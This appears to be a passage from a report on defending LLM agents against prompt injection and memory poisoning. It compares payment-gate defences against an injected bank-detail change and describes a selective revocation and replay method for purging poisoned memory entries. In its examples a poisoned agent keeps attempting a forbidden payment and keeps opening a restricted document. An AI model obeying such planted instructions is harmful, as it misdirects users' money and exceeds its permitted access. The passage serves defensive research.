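| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 |

Denying the call prevents the theft, but the bill often goes unpaid. Strip and retry completed more tasks, but the agent kept attempting the same forbidden payment, and the gate had to block 31 calls. Repair achieved the same result with far fewer blocked calls.

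A repair can be wrong if the trusted value is out of date. If the letter is genuine and the supplier has changed banks, the gate would replace the new account with the old one and send the money to the wrong place. For a change of bank details, it would be safer to ask a person, who can call the supplier on a known number.

### Removing a bad entry and its descendants

Lineage also helps after an attack has succeeded. MemoryDojo showed that an agent can copy malicious content into later entries, so deleting the planted entry may not be enough. If the pipeline records each entry's parents, it can find every entry that descends from the planted one.

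Uyar (2026), in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, tests a recovery method that uses such a record. Here "replay" means running the agent's legitimate writes again, and has nothing to do with replay attacks. An operator identifies the malicious source, called the root, and the system proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds all stored descendants of the root and revokes them.
2. It repeats the writes that produced them, leaving out the malicious input.
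3. If it can't safely separate the clean input from the malicious one, it returns to an earlier checkpoint and repeats everything after that point.

In one example, an agent reads a file of travel rules with an instruction to look up reimbursements in a restricted document. The agent saves this instruction as a working method, along with a harmless fact about contractor rates. In later sessions it keeps opening the restricted document. After an operator marks the reading of the file as suspicious, the system revokes four entries and repeats two writes. The agent then goes back to using the public travel policy and still has the contractor rates.

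Uyar compared the method with alternatives in scripted tests on eight series of tasks. Some agents stored separate memories, and others kept one running summary. The table covers attacks with an openly malicious instruction.

| Recovery method | Attack still works | Harmless knowledge kept | Model calls after detection, separate memories | Model calls after detection, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
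| None | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Deleting the root | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Resetting the whole memory | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoking descendants without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Only rollback and selective replay kept any harmless knowledge. With separate memories, selective replay needed about half as many model calls as rollback. The proportional saving on recovery itself is probably larger, because the count was 8 even without any recovery, so it presumably includes the agent's normal work in later sessions. If so, recovery took one extra call with selective replay and nine with rollback.

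With a running summary, the system saved nothing because it always fell back on rollback. Each version of the summary mixes old and new text, so almost everything written after the attack derives from the malicious source. This is another case of over-labelling, but better labels wouldn't help here because the same entry contains both malicious and harmless content.

Uyar also ran two of the task series three times each with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B, and separate memories. The attack continued in all six runs without recovery, but in all six with selective replay it stopped and the agent answered the later questions correctly. The method had looked strongest in these settings. Running summaries gave less stable results with real models. Subtler attacks rarely persisted even without recovery, so they hardly tested the method.

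The agent in these tests could only search and read local files. In a pipeline that makes payments, returning to a checkpoint could also make used approvals valid again, as in the attacks on restored agents. Uyar doesn't try to undo earlier actions, so a payment to the wrong account would have to be handled separately.

The method also assumes that someone already knows which source was malicious and that the record of parents is complete. An audit like NeuroTaint's could help find the source. If the pipeline never recorded an entry's link to that source, revocation would miss the entry. Recovery is therefore safer if it follows every recorded parent, including those whose weights were too low to affect the trust label.
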